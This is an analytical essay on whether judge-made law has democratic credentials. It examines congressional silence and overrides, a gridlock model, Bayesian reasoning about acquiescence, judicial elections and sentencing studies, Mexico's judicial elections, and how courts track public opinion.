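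Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, observed that Congress had not amended the Act to reject Weber. He admitted that inaction is not always good evidence of approval, but thought it was here, because Weber had been so widely publicised that legislators could hardly have missed it, and none had even proposed a bill to reverse it. Congress did respond when it disliked another reading of the same statute. In General Electric Co. v. Gilbert (1976), the Court held that excluding pregnancy from a company's disability plan was not sex discrimination, and within two years Congress passed the Pregnancy Discrimination Act to reverse it.

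Justice Scalia called "vindication by congressional inaction" a canard. He wrote that Congress may fail to act because it approves of the law as it stands, but also because its members cannot agree on a change, do not know about the ruling, do not care about it, or are afraid to vote on it. He also argued that a court interpreting the Civil Rights Act should ask what the Congress of 1964 enacted, regardless of what a later Congress wants.

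Brennan's point about bills is stronger than it may look, because a single member can introduce one. The obstacles to passing a statute therefore don't explain why nobody proposes it. Scalia's point about the wrong Congress matters more for interpretation than for democratic credentials. If today's legislators accept Weber, that is a reason to think the public's current representatives are content with it, whatever their predecessors meant. But Congress's procedure for making its acceptance known is to pass a bill.

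### Re-enactment and codification

A legislature does more than stay silent when it reenacts a statute without changing the words a court has interpreted. American courts presume that Congress knew about the settled interpretation and adopted it. The presumption is reasonable, since members who disliked the interpretation could have tried to amend the bill before them.

In Girouard v. United States (1946), the Supreme Court refused to treat re-enactment of a statute as conclusive proof that Congress endorsed the Court's reading of it. Between 1929 and 1931, the Court had held that people who would not promise to bear arms could not become citizens. Bills to reverse those rulings failed in one Congress after another, and in 1940 Congress re-enacted the citizenship oath without relevant change. James Girouard, a Seventh-day Adventist, was willing to serve in the army but not to fight. The Court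 overruled the earlier cases by five votes to three and held that he could become a citizen. Justice William Douglas wrote that it is "at best treacherous" to find a rule of law in congressional silence alone.

Chief Justice Harlan Stone dissented, although he had thought one of the earlier rulings wrong when the Court made it. He thought Congress had since considered the question and adopted the answer he disliked. Stone had the better argument on the evidence of what legislators had done, since they had heard the case for change at hearings and on the floor, then voted for the old words. In 1950, however, Congress rewrote the oath so that religious objectors could promise noncombatant service. That statute showed that Congress accepted Girouard, because members had voted on the rule itself. Lawyers call this codification, and a codified precedent has much the same democratic credentials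 as any other part of a statute.

Courts sometimes infer that a legislature endorsed a precedent from amendments that re-enacted very little of the statute. One of the amendments Kagan listed in Kimble lengthened the patent term in 1994, as part of a law implementing a world trade agreement. Members voting on that agreement were probably not thinking about royalties on expired patents. An amendment to one part of a statute is weak evidence that the legislature endorsed a precedent on another part, unless the record shows that somebody raised that precedent.

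### How often Congress overrides the Court

Until 1991, most scholars assumed that Congress rarely corrected the Supreme Court's readings of statutes. William Eskridge, a law professor, then searched the House and Senate committee reports for every mention of a decision interpreting a statute, and checked whether the final statute had changed the decision's rule or result. He found that Congress had overridden 121 decisions between 1967 and 1990.

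Hasen (2013), in *End of the Dialogue?*, used the same method for later years and reported a collapse in overrides. Christiansen and Eskridge (2014), in *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011*, thought the method had become less reliable because committee reports discussed court rulings less after 1990. They also looked up the later history of every Supreme Court decision from 1964 to 2010 in Westlaw, a legal database, and read the statutes linked to each decision. They counted a statute as an override if it reversed a ruling, or changed it enough that the same case or later ones would be decided differently.

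| Count | Years | Main method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eskridge | 1967–1990 | Committee reports | 121 decisions overridden |
| Hasen | 1975–2012 | Committee reports | Average per two-year Congress: 12 in 1975–1990, 5.8 in 1991–2000, 2.8 in 2001–2012 |
| Christiansen and Eskridge | 1967–2011 | Committee reports and Westlaw histories | 275 decisions overridden by 286 provisions |

The two later counts disagree about the 1990s. Hasen's figures fall by half, while Christiansen and Eskridge call the decade a golden age, with 86 decisions overridden in four Congresses. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an override. Only about a fifth of the overrides in Christiansen and Eskridge's longer count rebuked the Court for misreading a statute. Most updated an area such as bankruptcy or copyright law, often decades after the decision and with votes from both parties. *Conscious Congressional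 Overriding of the Supreme Court, Gridlock, and Partisan Politics*, a reply by Buatti and Hasen, defends counting only cases in which Congress set out to change the Court's rule. Their narrower count is more useful for assessing acquiescence, because the argument from acquiescence assumes that Congress notices rulings and corrects the ones it dislikes.

Both sides agree that overrides became scarce after 1998. Hasen blames polarisation between the parties and concludes that the Court's reading of a statute is now final almost as often as its reading of the Constitution. Christiansen and Eskridge answered that polarisation was already rising in the 1990s, when overrides peaked, and thought the decline might be temporary. As a test, they proposed Vance v. Ball State University (2013), which narrowed the definition of a supervisor in workplace harassment cases and so made it harder to hold employers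 responsible. The ruling shared several features with rulings Congress had overridden in the past, including a close vote and a dissent by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg urging Congress to act. They wrote that the downturn was probably long-term if Congress did not override the ruling that decade, and Congress did not override it.

The counts stop in 2011 and 2012, and evidence since then is less systematic. Roll Call's *In Congress, a bipartisan annoyance with the Supreme Court* (2026) dates the last direct response to a ruling to 2009. That is too early. Christiansen and Eskridge list an override in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act of 2022 gave workers more protection than the Court had allowed them in a 2015 case. But Roll Call is right that such responses are rare. Since 2010 the Court has narrowed what inventors can patent, and for nearly a decade members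 of both parties have introduced bills to change the resulting rules, but all of the bills have stalled.

### Lilly Ledbetter's pay

The response to Ledbetter v. Goodyear Tire & Rubber Co. (2007) shows that Congress can dislike a ruling and still fail to reverse it. Lilly Ledbetter worked at a Goodyear tire plant for 19 years. By the end of 1997 she earned $3,727 a month, while the lowest-paid man in the same job earned $4,286. A jury found that Goodyear had discriminated against her, but the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that she had complained too late. The Civil Rights Act gave her 180 days, which the Court counted from each decision about her pay. Most of those decisions were years old, and she had not known what her colleagues earned.

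Ginsburg read her dissent aloud and invited Congress to correct the Court. The House voted 225 to 199 that July to restart the deadline for filing a claim with every discriminatory pay cheque. In April 2008 the Senate voted 56 to 42 to take up the bill, short of the 60 votes needed. President George W. Bush had also threatened a veto. Democrats gained seats in the 2008 election, and Barack Obama won the presidency. The Senate passed the bill by 61 votes to 36 in January 2009, and it became the first bill Obama signed.

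By the summer of 2008, a majority in each house had voted against the ruling, so it would have been wrong to infer approval from Congress's failure to act. The ruling stood for 20 months, and it fell because an election changed a few seats. If the election had gone the other way, the ruling might have lasted for decades, and later courts might have cited its age as evidence that Congress accepted it.

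### A model of gridlock

A simple model shows how wide a range of rulings can survive in this way. Political scientists use the term "veto player" for anyone who must agree before a change can be made. In the model, a statute gives workers a "reasonable time" to complain about their pay, and the 100 senators disagree about how long that should be. Senator 1 wants one day, senator 2 wants two, and so on up to senator 100, who wants 100. Each senator votes for whichever option is closer to the limit he or she wants. The model leaves out the House and the president for now and assumes that a bill needs 60 votes.

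Suppose a court decides that a reasonable time is 57 days. Senators 1 to 53 would vote for a bill to make it 50 days, because 50 is closer than 57 to the limit each of them prefers. That is a majority, but it is seven short of the 60 votes needed. A bill for 56 days would get the votes of senators 1 to 56, the most that any limit below 57 could get. A longer limit would get at most the votes of the 43 senators who prefer more than 57 days. So the ruling stands, although 53 senators would rather have 50 days.

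If the court had chosen 70 days, a bill for 60 days would get 64 votes and pass. Repeating this arithmetic for every possible ruling shows that any limit from 41 to 60 days would survive, because no bill to change it could get 60 votes. This range is called the gridlock interval.

If the example also includes a president who wants 80 days, the president would veto any bill that shortened a 67-day limit. Overriding the veto would take 67 votes in the Senate, and only 66 senators want fewer than 67 days. The gridlock interval now runs from 41 to 67 days, and Congress would leave any of those 27 limits in place. Its inaction therefore wouldn't show that the senators approved of the limit the court picked.

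Real legislation has more dimensions than this. Supporters of an unpopular change can trade votes for it or put it in a large bill that members have other reasons to pass, as they did when they added the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act to a spending package. Committee chairs and party leaders can also keep a bill from the floor even when it has the votes to pass, which widens the interval. But the basic prediction has some support. Uribe, Spriggs and Hansford's *The Influence of Congressional Preferences on Legislative Overrides of Supreme Court Decisions* (2014) found that between 1946 and 1990 Congress was more likely to override a ruling the further the ruling was from what the pivotal legislators wanted.

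### How far silence should change one's mind

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, makes it possible to put a number on this. To update the odds that Congress approves of a ruling, one multiplies them by a ratio:

odds after silence = odds before × (chance of silence if Congress approves ÷ chance of silence if Congress dislikes the ruling)

Suppose, for illustration, that before looking at what Congress did, it seems equally likely to approve of a ruling or dislike it. Suppose also that Congress never overrides rulings it approves of and overrides 5 percent of those it dislikes. Silence is then 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times as likely after a ruling Congress approves of as after one it dislikes. Silence therefore raises the probability of approval from 50 percent to 51.3 percent.

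Nobody knows how often Congress overrides rulings it dislikes, because nobody can observe which rulings it privately dislikes. Law & Liberty's *Constitutional Overrides?* reports that studies typically find Congress overrides less than 10 percent of the Court's readings of statutes, perhaps much less. That figure includes rulings Congress was happy with, so the rate for disliked ones must be higher. For example, if Congress disliked half of the Court's readings and overrode 10 percent of the total, it would have overridden 20 percent of the ones it disliked.

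| Share of disliked rulings that Congress overrides (illustrative) | Probability of approval after silence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 51.3% |
| 20% | 55.6% |
| 50% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 90.9% |

Silence is strong evidence of endorsement only near the bottom of the table, where a legislature corrects nearly every reading it dislikes. Hasen's figures suggest that Congress has become less likely to make such corrections, so its silence about a 2015 ruling is probably weaker evidence than its silence about a 1980 ruling was at the time.

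The calculation still overstates how strongly silence indicates approval, because it assumes that Congress has an opinion on each ruling. Most rulings are technical, and most members have never heard of them. Suppose instead that a majority approves of 20 percent of rulings, dislikes 20 percent and has no view on the other 60 percent. With the 5 percent override rate for disliked rulings, silence raises the probability of approval from 20 percent to 20.2 percent. Even if Congress overrode every ruling it disliked, the probability would reach only 25 percent, because Congress would also stay silent on the rulings it had no view on.

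Defenders of old precedents can answer that Congress has many chances to override a ruling, but later silences add evidence mainly when elections have changed who holds the deciding votes. If each new Congress had an independent 5 percent chance of overriding a disliked ruling, the ruling would have about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten Congresses, or 20 years. Ten silences would then raise the probability of approval from 50 to about 63 percent, which is more than a trivial change. But the chances are not independent. Because most members keep their seats and the Senate's rules stay the same, a ruling inside the gridlock interval usually remains there when the next Congress arrives.

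### When silence is good evidence

On this reasoning, a legislature's silence is informative when legislators would very probably have corrected a ruling they disliked. That requires them to know and care about the ruling, and to be able to change it without much difficulty.

Congress's silence does not necessarily show that it endorses a ruling, even a prominent one. Bostock was front-page news in 2020, and Congress has since neither reversed it nor written it into the Civil Rights Act. The House passed a bill in 2021 that would have confirmed protection for gay and transgender workers, but the Senate did not vote on it. Both sides cared about the issue, but neither had the 60 votes it needed in the Senate, so Congress's inaction is almost no evidence of what a majority wanted.

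How easily the legislature could have changed the rule matters more. A British common law rule that several governments of different parties have left alone has some claim to their consent, because each could easily have reversed it. Canadian legislatures answered most of the early Charter rulings against their laws, so observers had more reason to notice when they did not. Congress could make its silence more informative by making overrides easier. Christiansen and Eskridge suggest a fast track, without filibusters, for questions that six justices refer to Congress and that congressional committees take up. Sen. Whitehouse's office describes a bill that would create a similar procedure for responding to the Court, modelled on the Congressional Review Act.

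It also matters who lost in court. Federal agencies have lawyers who follow the Court closely and staff who help draft bills. According to Christiansen and Eskridge, an agency was noticeably involved in 70 percent of the overrides they found, and Congress took the agency's side in about three-quarters of those. Very few overrides helped prisoners or the poor. If Congress leaves a defeat for the Justice Department in place, someone with good access to legislators has probably either asked them to override it or decided that the ruling was tolerable. A defeat for prisoners may stand because nobody with influence asked Congress to reverse it. Marshall made the same point about Flood's 600 fellow players.

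Repeated re-enactment of a statute is the best evidence, short of codification, that a legislature endorses a court's reading, if legislators discussed the ruling before they voted. Each vote gives the ruling's opponents a new chance to amend the statute, and each new group of members takes some responsibility for the result. Even then, an opponent of the ruling may vote for the statute because losing it would be worse than keeping one bad precedent.

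### Overridden precedents that courts keep using

An inference from Congress's silence is sound only if Congress was silent, and courts often fail to check. *Communication Breakdown* (Widiss, 2020) describes a study by Widiss and Brian Broughman that compared Supreme Court decisions the Court later overruled, decisions Congress overrode, and similar decisions that were neither overruled nor overridden. For each decision, they counted the later citations that treated it as good law and subtracted those that warned against it, from five years before the overruling or override to ten years after.

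Net citations to a decision soon fell steeply when the Supreme Court overruled it, but when Congress overrode a decision, they declined at almost the same slow rate as citations to decisions that had been neither overruled nor overridden. Widiss calls overridden decisions that courts continue to follow "shadow precedents". The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how completely and openly each decision had lost its authority, and for new statutes usually applying only to later events. Citation counts cannot prove that any one court made a mistake, because part of an overridden decision may still be valid. But Widiss also read cases decided after Congress broadened the definition of disability in 2008, and found judges still applying the old Supreme Court definition.

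Widiss blames the research tools more than defiance by judges. Westlaw and Lexis mark a precedent as doubtful mainly when another court says so. Overridden decisions took more than four years on average to receive any warning, and only about 20 percent of overridden Supreme Court decisions received a red flag, Westlaw's strongest warning.

When Congress overrides a court's reading of one statute, courts can also read too much into its silence about similar statutes. In 1991 Congress changed the test for proving what caused an act of discrimination under one part of the Civil Rights Act, and a House committee expected courts to read similar statutes the same way. The Supreme Court later treated Congress's failure to amend the age discrimination statute as a deliberate choice and applied a different test to age discrimination claims. Widiss thinks this approach expects too much of legislators,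 who would have to find and amend every similar provision in federal law to avoid an inference they never intended.

An AI system that learned the law mainly from judicial opinions would probably pick up the same shadow precedents and might treat their frequent citation as a sign of broad acceptance. Widiss advises judges to begin with the statute's current text and check whether Congress amended it after the precedent, and this advice would help the AI system too.

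## Whether electing judges makes their law more democratic

The complaint that judge-made law comes from unelected officials fits federal courts much better than state courts. Most American common law is state law, and since Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins (1938), federal judges have generally had to follow state courts on subjects such as negligence and contracts. Most state judges face voters at some point. In a primer on methods of choosing judges, Gordon (2024) reports that 87 percent of about 10,000 state judges do, although the figure comes from a 2002 article.

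New York elected the judges of its highest court until 1977, so most of the judges who decided MacPherson had been elected, as had most of those who struck down the state's workers' compensation law in Ives. Being elected did not stop the Ives judges from overruling the legislature, but elections gave voters a way to respond. William Werner, who wrote the Ives opinion, ran for chief judge in 1913 and lost, and in the same election voters amended the state constitution to undo his ruling.

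### How states choose their judges

States select judges by several methods, and many use different methods for different courts. Gordon's counts below cover how justices are selected for their first term on a state's highest court.

| Method | How it works | States |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan election | Candidates compete, with party labels on the ballot | 7 |
| Nonpartisan election | Candidates compete, without party labels on the ballot | 14 |
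| Appointment with a commission | A commission recommends candidates and the governor appoints | 22 |
| Appointment without a commission | The governor chooses, often with the consent of another body | 5 |
| Legislative appointment | The state legislature chooses | 2 |

Democracy Docket's *How State Supreme Court Justices Are Selected* lists eight states with partisan elections. The extra one is probably New Mexico, where the governor appoints a justice who must then win a partisan election.

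Many appointed justices also face voters later. In 18 states, justices who want another term run unopposed in a retention election, where voters choose only whether to keep them. According to Ballotpedia's *State supreme court elections, 2026*, only 12 states have high court justices who never face voters.

Trial judges are more likely than high court judges to run against an opponent. The Brennan Center's *Judicial Selection* (2015) counted 21 states with nonpartisan elections for trial courts and 11 with partisan ones, compared with 15 and 7 for high courts. But even in states with contested elections, the governor usually fills high court seats that open mid-term. A judge in an elected office may therefore have reached the bench by appointment and first faced voters as the incumbent.

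Incumbent justices usually win. The political scientist Melinda Gann Hall found that between 1980 and 1994 voters defeated 8.3 percent of the state high court justices who sought another term, and 18.8 percent of those who ran in partisan elections.

### Accountability and independence

The case for electing judges starts from the fact that the law often doesn't settle a case. Gordon argues that voters have reason to want a say because judges must rely partly on their own values when the law is silent or vague, and because their decisions may affect many people besides the parties. Both reasons apply when a high court decides whether a manufacturer owes a duty to strangers. Elected judges also have a better answer than appointed ones when Waldron's citizen asks why these people got to decide, because they can say that the citizen had a vote.

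The case for appointment is that judges should apply the law in the same way whether or not the people in court are popular. A criminal defendant or a member of a despised religion needs a judge who won't lose office for ruling in their favour. In 1995 Steven Croley, a law professor, reversed Bickel's phrase "counter-majoritarian difficulty" and called this problem the "majoritarian difficulty". He asked how judges who must please a majority to keep their jobs can protect anyone from that majority. Independence can also serve democracy, because a judge who fears today's legislative majority may refuse to enforce what an earlier majority enacted.

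The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole set out the conflict in a 2004 model. A judge knows more about a case than voters do, but may not share their values. If her job is secure, she does what she thinks best, which may not be what voters would want. If she needs their votes, she may do what they currently believe is right, even when she knows they would change their minds if they saw the evidence. Maskin and Tirole call this pandering. A judge has the most reason to pander when she badly wants to stay in office and voters are unlikely to learn the facts before the election.

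The threat of losing office restrains a judge with unusual values but also tempts a good judge to pander, so no way of choosing judges removes both problems. In Böckenförde's terms, election strengthens a judge's personal legitimation, because the people choose the judge directly, but weakens substantive legitimation if the judge then bends the law to please them.

### Sentences as elections approach

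Researchers have looked for pandering mostly in trial courts, where judges handle many similar cases, often assigned at random. *Accountability and Coercion* (Huber and Gordon 2004) examined 22,095 Pennsylvania sentences from the 1990s for aggravated assault, robbery and rape. The state's trial judges face a retention election every ten years, and judges in the same district face it in different years. If judges ignored elections, their sentences should not depend on how near the next one is.

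Judges gave longer sentences as their elections approached. Between the start and end of a term, the increase was 24 to 37 percent of the median sentence of about 12 months. Huber and Gordon attribute at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of prison time to this effect. It remained when they compared each judge's sentences only with others by the same judge, so it does not simply reflect harsher judges happening to be closer to an election. Prosecutors' campaigns are also an unlikely cause, because prosecutors run every four years.

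Huber and Gordon attribute the effect to voters hearing mainly about sentences that look too light. Newspapers report new crimes by people who recently left prison, but voters learn little from prisoners' complaints about long sentences because nearly every prisoner makes them. A judge who wants to avoid trouble therefore has a reason to be harsher, whatever local people think about crime. The effect was largest in the most liberal districts, where sentences had the most room to rise, which fits this explanation.

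Cohen, Klement and Neeman (2015), in *Judicial Decision Making*, read Pennsylvania's data differently. They found that judges with a reputation for harshness became more lenient before elections, while lenient judges became harsher. That pattern would be easier to defend as a form of accountability than a general push towards longer sentences.

An experiment that Huber and Gordon cite supports the worry about pandering. Almost everyone who read a newspaper account of a case wanted a longer sentence than the judge had given. Far fewer of those who read a more detailed account of the court proceedings thought the sentence too lenient. A judge who follows public opinion about sentencing may be following opinions that people would drop if they had sat through the trial.

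Berdejó and Yuchtman (2012), in *Crime, Punishment, and Politics*, found a similar cycle in Washington State, where trial judges run in nonpartisan elections every four years. Sentences for assault, murder, rape and robbery were about 10 percent, or 6.8 months, longer at the end of the election cycle than at the beginning. Judges also exceeded the range in the state's sentencing guidelines 50 percent more often.

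Three checks make other explanations less likely. The cycle did not appear among judges in their final term before retiring, or in sentences for less serious crimes. Sentences in neighbouring Oregon, which elects its judges on a different schedule, did not follow Washington's pattern. The judges who did respond had little to fear, since sitting judges filed for re-election 456 times in the period and faced a primary rival only 39 times.

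The pattern appears in only some states. Christian Dippel and Michael Poyker collected sentencing data from ten states and found cycles in only three, Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Elections Make Judges Less 'Tough-on-Crime' Than Previously Thought*. In *How Common Are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing*, they say they think the best explanation is that judicial elections are more competitive in some states than in others. Electing judges may therefore change little where they run unopposed.

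These studies are good evidence that elections can change what judges do, but they cannot show which sentences were right. Judges may be too harsh before an election or too lenient after it. Gordon points out that someone who thinks they are too lenient could conclude that the state should hold elections more often. A study of Kansas found that the extra punishment before elections fell entirely on Black defendants. That pattern is harder to defend as a correction of leniency, and it is the kind of injustice that opponents of elections fear.

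The studies are also only indirect evidence about judge-made law, because a trial judge's sentence sets no precedent. An elected judge could pander to voters when sentencing a robber without changing any rule that applies to other people.

### Death penalty rulings in high courts

High courts do set precedents, but they are harder to compare. According to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Elected Judges Uphold More Death Sentences, Study Finds*, Reuters found that courts in 15 states with elected justices reversed 11 percent of the death sentences they reviewed, while courts in seven states with appointed justices reversed 26 percent. But states that elect their justices may also have different laws, prosecutors and juries, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of those differences from the effect of elections.

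*Judicial Selection and Death Penalty Decisions* (Canes-Wrone, Clark and Kelly 2014) partly addresses this problem by including states that changed how they select judges, and judges who served both before and after a change. It covers more than 12,000 votes by justices in about 2,000 cases between 1980 and 2006. States automatically send death sentences to their highest court, so the justices could not avoid controversial cases by declining to hear them.

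Canes-Wrone and her colleagues found that judges face more pressure in nonpartisan elections than in partisan ones, which lawyers' organisations have long regarded as the greatest threat to judicial independence. Where a bare majority of the public supported the death penalty, the same judge was 35 percentage points more likely to uphold a death sentence after a state changed from partisan to nonpartisan elections. They attribute this to the lack of party labels, without which an advertisement accusing a justice of freeing murderers may be all that a voter knows about the candidates.

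Justices in partisan elections responded more to the strength of public support for the death penalty. When about 60 percent of a state's public backed it, they upheld death sentences only slightly more than half the time, but the rate rose steeply as support grew. Justices who needed reappointment by politicians behaved much the same way, so appointment doesn't protect judges from public opinion if they need elected officials to grant them another term.

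None of this was visible before 1986. That year, California's voters removed Chief Justice Rose Bird and two colleagues after a campaign about their death penalty votes, and interest groups then began targeting justices in other states. The timing fits the idea that judges respond to elections only when they think they might lose one, although other things also changed in those years.

The 35-point figure needs some caution. The comparison of the same judges before and after the change depends heavily on Arkansas and North Carolina, the only states that moved from partisan to nonpartisan elections during the later part of the study. The death penalty is also an unusually prominent issue. A justice who worries about an advertisement on a murder case may not think about voters when deciding how long a homeowner has to sue a builder.

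### Whether elected judges write worse law

Choi, Gulati and Posner (2007), in *Professionals or Politicians*, studied the full range of work by every state's highest court from 1998 to 2000, using data on 408 judges and 27,596 majority opinions. They expected to confirm the usual view that appointed judges are better. They measured output by the number of opinions a judge wrote, quality by how often courts elsewhere cited those opinions, and independence by how willing a judge was to write against colleagues from the same party.

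Elected judges wrote more opinions, but courts in other states cited the average opinion by an appointed judge more often. Which group had more influence overall depends on whether the figures are adjusted for differences between the states and the judges. Before adjustment, a year's work by an appointed judge received an average of 15.0 outside citations, compared with 11.3 for a judge chosen in a partisan election. After adjustment, Choi and his colleagues found that the elected judges had more influence. They found no clear difference in independence between the two groups.

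The study suggests that the two systems attract different people. In this account, elected judges behave like politicians and try to give many local people an adequate answer quickly, while appointed judges behave like professionals and want other lawyers to admire their work. This is plausible, but the study compares states during one period, so it cannot show that a state would get different opinions if it changed how it selects judges. Citations also measure how useful an opinion is to other judges better than they measure whether its rule is good for the people who live under it.

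*To Elect or to Appoint*, a study of criminal decisions in state high courts, is less favourable to elections. It concludes that justices shielded from voters have better information, change their minds more readily and make fewer mistakes. Because nobody can observe a judge's mistakes directly, the study infers them from a mathematical model of how judges vote together, so the reliability of its result depends on the model.

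The evidence closest to common law concerns injury cases. Alexander Tabarrok and Eric Helland found in 1999 that awards against out-of-state defendants were higher where judges faced partisan elections. Such judges may be serving their voters well, but an out-of-state company and its workers and shareholders elsewhere cannot vote in their elections. If the same incentive shapes a court's precedents, electing judges makes those precedents more democratic for the state's residents at the expense of outsiders who must also obey them.

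### Campaign money

Candidates for judge need money, and some of the people most willing to give it have cases in court. In 2002 a West Virginia jury ordered the A.T. Massey Coal Company to pay $50 million to Hugh Caperton and his companies. While Massey prepared its appeal, its chief executive, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help Brent Benjamin defeat a sitting justice of the state's highest court. Benjamin won, refused to step aside from the case, and joined a three-to-two decision in Massey's favour.

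In Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co. (2009), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that Benjamin's participation had denied Caperton due process because the spending created a serious risk of bias. The state court reheard the appeal without Benjamin, and Massey still won. The ruling covers only extreme cases, and ordinary contributions from lawyers and businesses rarely force a judge to step aside.

Wisconsin's elections have since become far more expensive. In April 2025, candidates and their supporters spent more than $100 million on the race for one state supreme court seat, a record for an American judicial election. Elon Musk and groups he funded spent over $20 million of that supporting the conservative candidate, Brad Schimel, while Musk's company Tesla was suing the state over a law that stopped it from opening dealerships. Schimel lost to Susan Crawford by about ten percentage points. The election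 for another seat in April 2026 drew much less money because the liberal justices were certain to keep their majority whoever won.

Wisconsin is also the best recent example of voters influencing judge-made law. In 2023 Janet Protasiewicz ran for the state supreme court as a supporter of abortion rights and called the state's legislative districts "rigged". She won by 11 points, which gave the liberals a majority. The court threw out the districts that December. In July 2025 it held that later statutes had displaced the 1849 abortion ban. Both votes were four to three, with Protasiewicz in the majority.

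Few precedents have a clearer link to an election than these two. About 1.8 million people voted, and they knew what was at stake. But a lawyer defending the old districts had to argue before a judge who had already called them rigged. Since 2002, the Supreme Court has allowed judicial candidates to announce their views on disputed legal issues. A candidate who does so gives voters useful information but makes hearings on those issues look somewhat less fair.

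### Mexico's election of its judges

Mexico went further than any American state. A 2024 constitutional reform, championed by President Andrés Manuel López Obrador, required all the country's judges to be elected, from local courts to the Supreme Court. On June 1, 2025, voters elected all nine Supreme Court justices, about half of the other federal judges and many state judges.

About 13 percent of voters took part in Mexico's 2025 judicial election, compared with roughly 60 percent in the presidential election a year earlier. Voters received six ballots for the federal courts alone, with long lists of candidates they had mostly never heard of. Parties could not campaign for candidates, but people around the country handed out guides, known as *acordeones* (slang for cheat sheets), that told voters which candidates' numbers to write down. All nine winning candidates for the Supreme Court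 had appeared on these guides. Three had sat on the old court as López Obrador's nominees, and critics saw most of the others as close to his party, Morena.

Mexico's electoral authority confirmed the Supreme Court result by six votes to five, and the electoral tribunal refused by three votes to two to annul it. Supporters of the reform can fairly say that López Obrador announced his plans for the courts before his party won the 2024 elections by a wide margin. But that supports the democratic credentials of the reform much more than those of the judges, since so few people took part in choosing them.

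Legislators have since changed the arrangements, and the remaining judgeships will go to a vote in 2028, according to Villarreal's *Reforma judicial obliga a estados a cambiar sus leyes* (2026). States have had to adjust their own plans. Mexico City's congress voted 46 to 17 to postpone the city's judicial election to June 2028, according to Vanguardia's *Congreso de CDMX aprueba aplazar elección judicial hasta 2028* (2026). Diario Amanecer's *Renovación del Poder Judicial mexiquense concluirá en 2028* (2026) reports that the State of Mexico has made the same change and created a commission to coordinate the committees that vet candidates. Better vetting could help voters by shortening the lists of candidates, but it also gives more influence to whoever controls the committees.

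José Ramón Cossío, a former Supreme Court justice, told El Universal that the new judges had not yet earned legitimacy and could do so only through their rulings (Rodríguez, 2026, *A un año de elección judicial*). Cossío belonged to the old appointed court, so he isn't a neutral observer. He also means something different by legitimacy than the reform's supporters, who think it comes from the vote.

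### How much an elected court's precedent should count

A court's precedents are binding whether its judges are elected or appointed. New Jersey's governor appoints its justices and North Carolina's voters elect theirs, but people in both states have the same duty to follow their court's rules on negligence. An AI system that treats law as a constraint should therefore obey both courts' precedents equally.

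A precedent from an elected court can deserve somewhat more weight as evidence of what people value, but only if voters had a real chance to consider the issue. Wisconsin's abortion ruling meets that condition because abortion dominated a contested, high-turnout election. Most common law fails it, since hardly anyone chooses a judge for their views on matters like how to measure damages for a broken contract. An elected court's rule on that subject is no better evidence of public values than an appointed court's.

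Gordon thinks the case for elections is strongest for high courts, where the law is often unclear and a decision affects many people, and weakest for trial courts, where the danger of bias against particular defendants is greater. By the same reasoning, an elected court's rule about a matter that affects most residents in similar ways may reflect their views reasonably well. Its rules about criminal defendants or out-of-state companies deserve less trust, because the judges have something to gain by ruling against people who cannot vote or whom voters dislike. A ruling in favor of such a party shortly before an election is probably not pandering, so it is better evidence of what the judges thought the law required.

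## Whether court rulings and agency rules match public opinion

Federal judges and agency officials might reflect public opinion without facing elections, because elected politicians choose them or their bosses and because they live through the same events as everyone else. If their decisions usually match what most people want, an AI system could learn about public values from precedents and regulations as well as from statutes. Researchers have tested whether decisions match public opinion much more thoroughly for the Supreme Court than for agencies.

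### The Court and the governing majority

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *Decision-Making in a Democracy* (1957) that the Supreme Court never disagrees for long with the politicians who govern the country, because presidents appoint the justices and rarely choose ones who oppose their policies. Until then, presidents had appointed a new justice every 22 months on average, so a president could expect to fill about two seats in a four-year term.

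Dahl had no polls for most of the Court's history, so he compared its rulings with the wishes of a "lawmaking majority", meaning the members of Congress who passed a law and the president who approved it. He found 38 cases in which the Court struck down a federal law within four years of its passage, when that majority was probably still in power. Of these, 23 concerned major policies, and Congress and the president eventually got their way in 17 of those 23.

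Court rulings could take a long time to match public opinion. In 1916 Congress banned goods made with child labour from interstate commerce. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1918 by five votes to four, and in 1922 it rejected a tax with the same aim. Congress then proposed a constitutional amendment, but too few states ratified it. Congress passed a new law in 1938, which the Court upheld in 1941. Anyone studying federal law in 1930 would have found no general limit on child labour, although Congress had voted for one twice.

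Dahl's evidence is about politicians more than the public, because he used Congress as a rough stand-in for national opinion. He admitted that his grounds for doing so were uncertain. He also left out rulings on state laws, including Brown v. Board of Education.

Appointments have since become less regular. Presidents filled eight seats between 1994 and 2022, about one every three and a half years. Jimmy Carter filled none in four years, while Donald Trump filled three in his first term. *The U.S. Supreme Court Is Not a Dahlian Court* (Baumgardner and TerBeek, 2022) calls Dahl's view "no longer defensible". Appointments still move the Court towards the views of whoever wins elections, but slowly and unevenly. For example, the president elected in 1988 appointed Justice Thomas, who dissented in the 2026 tariff case.

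### Friedman's bungee cord

In *The Will of the People* (2009), the law professor Barry Friedman argued that the public influences the Supreme Court more directly than through appointments. He thought appointments explained less of the Court's agreement with public opinion than people assume, because justices serve for decades and often change their views. In his account, justices pay attention to public opinion mainly because they need other people to enforce their rulings and know that politicians can punish them. Americans have abolished courts, defied court orders and changed the Supreme Court's size. Friedman pictured the Court as tied to public opinion by a bungee cord, which lets it move some distance away before pulling it back.

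In a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Why Law Should Lead*, he describes a process in which the Court rules, the public responds, and the Court comes into line with public opinion once it has settled, sometimes much later. He did not claim that each ruling matches public opinion when it is issued. The death penalty fits this description, since the Court upheld new death penalty laws four years after Furman. School prayer does not fit well, because the Court barred official prayers in public schools in 1962 and Gallup still found 61 percent of Americans in favour of daily classroom prayer in 2014.

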